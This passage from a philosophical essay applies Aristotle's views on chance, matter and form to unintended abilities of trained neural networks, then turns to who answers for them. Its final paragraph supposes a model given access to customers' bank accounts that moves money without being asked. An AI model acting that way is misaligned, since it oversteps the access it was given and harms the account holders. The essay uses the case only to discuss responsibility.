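The defender of matter can reply that the two successful starts had something more definite, perhaps a pattern in their early layers that the other 18 lacked. Whether this would make matter the explanation depends on what we are asking. Sorabji (2002), in *Is our future fixed by causes that were in operation before we were born?*, gives the example of a technician who leaves a lump of uranium on a laboratory bench. A visitor looks in briefly and a radioactive particle hits him. According to most quantum physicists, there is no answer to why it hit him when so small a lump would seldom irradiate anyone at that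 angle. But if we ask why it hit him when these laboratories are normally safe, the uranium on the bench is a good answer, even though such a lump would rarely hit anybody.

The anagrams allow the same treatment. If we ask why a successful small model can solve them when an untrained network can't, the answer is that the developer trained it, and this is a good answer even though her recipe works only one time in ten. If we ask why this run succeeded when other runs of the same recipe failed, the answer has to be something the seed changed rather than the recipe. The seed changed the starting weights or the order of the data, and of these only the starting weights are matter. If we ask why large models usually succeed where small ones usually fail, the answer is again a choice the developer made, the size of the network.

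So matter can be the right answer to one question about an ability while the art is the right answer to another. But matter explains the difference only when it already has a definite character. In fine-tuning, an earlier maker may have produced that character, so the same question arises about that maker's work. Random starting weights don't raise this difficulty, because nobody arranged them, but if they contained a helpful pattern, it was there by chance.

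### Thirst, salty food and a violent death

An unintended capability may belong to neither the art nor the matter. It belongs to neither if it is accidental, because whatever belongs to an art or a material has its proper cause there, and accidental outcomes have no proper cause. For the same reason, no science deals with them. *Aristotle on Accidental Causation* supports an even stronger conclusion, since it argues that an incidental cause doesn't produce the effect at all.

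In *Metaphysics* VI.3, Aristotle gives his fullest reason for thinking that some things lack a proper cause. He says that some causes come to be and pass away without going through a process of coming to be, and that otherwise everything would happen of necessity. His example is a man who will die by violence if he goes out. He will go out if he is thirsty, and he will be thirsty if he eats salty food ("pungent" in Ross's translation). Tracing the conditions back in this way leads to something that either is the case now or isn't. If every link had a proper cause and followed from it inevitably, the man's meal would already settle whether he was going to die by violence.

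Aristotle accepts that some future events are settled in this way. A living man must die one day, because his body already contains opposites, such as hot and cold, that will destroy it. But it is still open whether he will die of disease or by violence. If we trace a violent death back, we reach a starting-point that doesn't lead back to anything further, and Aristotle says the chance outcome begins there.

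Sorabji explains how a chain of causes could stop like this, using details that the chapter leaves out. The man eats at one o'clock and goes to a well at two. Some ruffians, thrown out of a tavern for drunkenness, reach the well at the same time and kill him. Each arrival has an explanation, including why it happened at two, but the two explanations combined don't explain why the man and the ruffians arrived together. His death resulted from this coincidental meeting, but it was not itself a coincidence, because the ruffians killed him.

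Sorabji also imagines five aircraft crashing on the same day. A terrorist plot would explain why there were five. If one pilot was drunk, another plane had a broken bolt, and the rest crashed for other unrelated reasons, nothing explains why there were five. He thinks, as Aristotle does, that a cause is a kind of explanation, so he concludes that a coincidence has no cause.

A successful small training run could involve a coincidence of this sort. A random number generator explains why the run began with certain weights, and the history of the web explains why the training text contained certain anagrams, but neither explains why those weights happened to suit those anagrams. The developer's reason for choosing the generator's seed, such as picking 7 because it is her birthday, doesn't explain the match either.

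### Whether the chapter denies determinism

Scholars disagree about whether VI.3 denies determinism, the view that earlier events fix everything that happens later. Sorabji thinks Aristotle refutes the usual argument for it, which begins with the premise that everything has a cause. *Why There Are No Fresh Starts in Metaphysics Epsilon* replies that Aristotle is discussing explanation in these chapters, not what makes things inevitable, so they don't show that he rejected determinism.

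The reply seems right about coincidences. If earlier events determine that the man and the ruffians will both be at the well at two, those events also determine the meeting, whether or not anything explains it. Sorabji's example of a coincidence removes a premise from one argument for determinism but doesn't show that determinism is false. He needs the uranium example to show that a cause needn't make its effect inevitable.

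Aristotle's wording also gives the other side some support, because he says the manner of the man's death isn't settled yet and introduces the starting-point to avoid universal necessity. A determinist reading like Jordan's has to take this in some weaker sense. Perhaps, on such a reading, he means only that the meal alone doesn't settle how the man will die, since he adds that this depends on something else happening.

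The case for "neither" requires only that some outcomes lack an explanation of the right kind, whether or not they were inevitable.

### When researchers do explain it

Researchers have explained and predicted some unintended capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no science deals with them. Wurgaft and colleagues, for instance, could predict when their small networks would learn new tasks from a prompt and when they would rely on memorised ones.

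Once somebody has explained such capabilities, it is better to say that they were never accidental, and that people who called them so were mistaken, than to say that they have stopped being accidental. The latter is the natural reply, but it makes "accidental" mean "not yet explained", so that explaining an ability could change whether it is accidental.

Every claim that an ability belongs to neither art nor matter is therefore provisional. Anyone who says this of anagram-solving in small models is predicting that nobody will find a better description of the successful runs that shows the ability to be regular. The claim is still worth making because later work could show it to be wrong.

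Aristotle limited science to what happens always or for the most part, and he had no theory of probability. Today we can have a science of how often even true accidents occur, though it won't explain why a particular one did. If the recipe succeeds in 10% of runs, the developer can't say which of her next 100 small models will solve anagrams, but she can expect about 10 to do so, and the number will be between 4 and 16 about 97% of the time.

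### An ability that belongs to the network

Suppose a potter's bowl sags in the kiln and comes out with a lip. She didn't intend the lip, and other bowls from the same clay came out round. The bowl may have sagged by chance, but it now pours well every time because of the lip.

A fourth answer is that reliable unintended capabilities belong to the trained network itself. On this view, what a thing does because of its form belongs to that thing. A trained network's form is the arrangement of its weights, and its reliable abilities follow from that arrangement, much as a triangle's angle sum follows from its being a triangle. A small model's ability to solve anagrams can then be accidental relative to the training recipe but not to the finished model.

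This assumes that artefacts have forms, which is controversial. In her chapter *Artefacts as Hylomorphic Compounds* (Papandreou 2023), Papandreou argues that they do ("hylomorphic" means composed of matter and form). One of her arguments is that building a house brings a new thing into existence, whereas a man who learns music already existed and only acquires a new property. She also appeals to Aristotle's rule about naming things after their matter. We call a box "wooden" and not "wood", which suggests that the box is something other than the wood it came from.

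Most scholars take the opposite view, that an artefact has no form of its own, or that its so-called form is only an accidental property of some matter. They can point to *Physics* II.1, where Aristotle reports an argument by Antiphon. If someone planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood and not a bed, so the carpenter's arrangement of the wood was only incidental to it. Aristotle also often uses artefacts to argue against Plato's theory of Forms, according to a review of Papandreou's book in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* (BMCR 2024). In those passages he may say only as much about artefacts as his case against Plato needs, which makes them weaker evidence for either side.

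Both sides can agree that artefacts are not substances, the things that exist most fully in their own right. Cooper calls this the standard reading and cites Errol Katayama for it. Papandreou accepts it because, on her interpretation, nothing is a substance if its parts actually exist within it as separate things. This rules out a house, since the bricks in its walls are still bricks, but not a living body, whose parts exist in it only potentially. She therefore thinks a house is less unified than a horse but more unified than a heap.

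If Papandreou is right, a network can have abilities because of what it is. If her opponents are right, the abilities belong to matter that happens to be arranged in a certain way, so the fourth answer becomes a version of the one that attributes them to matter. On either view, the arrangement of a network's weights can explain why it solves anagrams, just as a hot poker burns wood because it is hot, even though being hot is accidental to iron.

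It is hard to say which arrangement of the weights counts as a network's form. If the form is the exact value of every weight, everything the network does follows from it, including a bizarre answer to one badly typed question. If it is the form that the developers had in mind, such as "a model that answers questions helpfully", anagram-solving doesn't follow from it. Aristotle's account favours the second, because he says in *Metaphysics* VII.7 that the products of art are things whose form is in the maker's soul. On this view, the two paths that Claude uses to add are not part of its form, because no developer had them in mind.

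The fourth answer works best if we take the form to be a mechanism that researchers can describe and that would survive small changes to the weights. Claude's two paths for addition may be an example, while the bizarre answer may depend on details that any further training would remove. This departs from Aristotle's account of artefacts, since people have to discover the form, as they do with living things. Cooper proposes a spectrum between artefacts and natural substances, on which AI systems come closer to the natural end as they become more autonomous. His comparison with a wind-up toy, which somebody else sets in motion, also shows how far networks are from the natural end, since a network doesn't begin its own training. His example of robots that reproduce is the xenobot, which scientists make from living frog cells, so we can learn little from it about language models.

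### Who has to answer for it

Explaining what caused an outcome is different from deciding who must answer for it. Suppose a gardener burns leaves on a windy day and the sparks set fire to his neighbour's shed. The gardener's art doesn't explain the fire, and the wind and dry wood contributed a good deal to it. But he chose to light the leaves when he could have waited for a calmer day, so the neighbour will still expect him to pay.

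Schillinger's reading of *Physics* II.4–6 in *Aristotle's Psychological Approach to the Idea of Luck* (2019) makes this separation easy. He argues that luck is a description or explanation of an action, not a cause of it. People speak of luck when an unexpected outcome seems to them to make a striking difference to how well somebody's life goes. If so, calling an outcome lucky doesn't make the agent's action less voluntary. His reading is harder to reconcile with II.6, where Aristotle puts luck among the causes, as a source of change. But on either view, the man went to the market voluntarily, even if the meeting there was lucky.

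A developer might also try to shift responsibility to earlier causes, by saying that a harmful habit was already in the base model or that her company's deadline forced her to release it. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (III.5), Aristotle says that voluntary actions have their origin in the agent. *Why There Are No Fresh Starts in Metaphysics Epsilon* argues that an action can originate in the agent even if we can trace both the action and the agent's character entirely to outside causes. On that reading, the decision to release the model is the developer's own even if everything about her has an earlier explanation. How much blame she deserves still depends on what she could have expected, which separates a misfortune from a mistake.

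The separation also works in the other direction. A locksmith who teaches an honest-seeming apprentice to open locks has produced the skill he intended, and he may be blameless if the apprentice later becomes a burglar. With AI, several people are often in the locksmith's position because, as Fourie notes, different people can impose ends on a system at different levels. One company may train a model and another may connect it to its own customers' bank accounts. If the model then moves money without being asked, the second company can't excuse itself by showing that the first company's training produced the habit, because the second company chose to give the model access.
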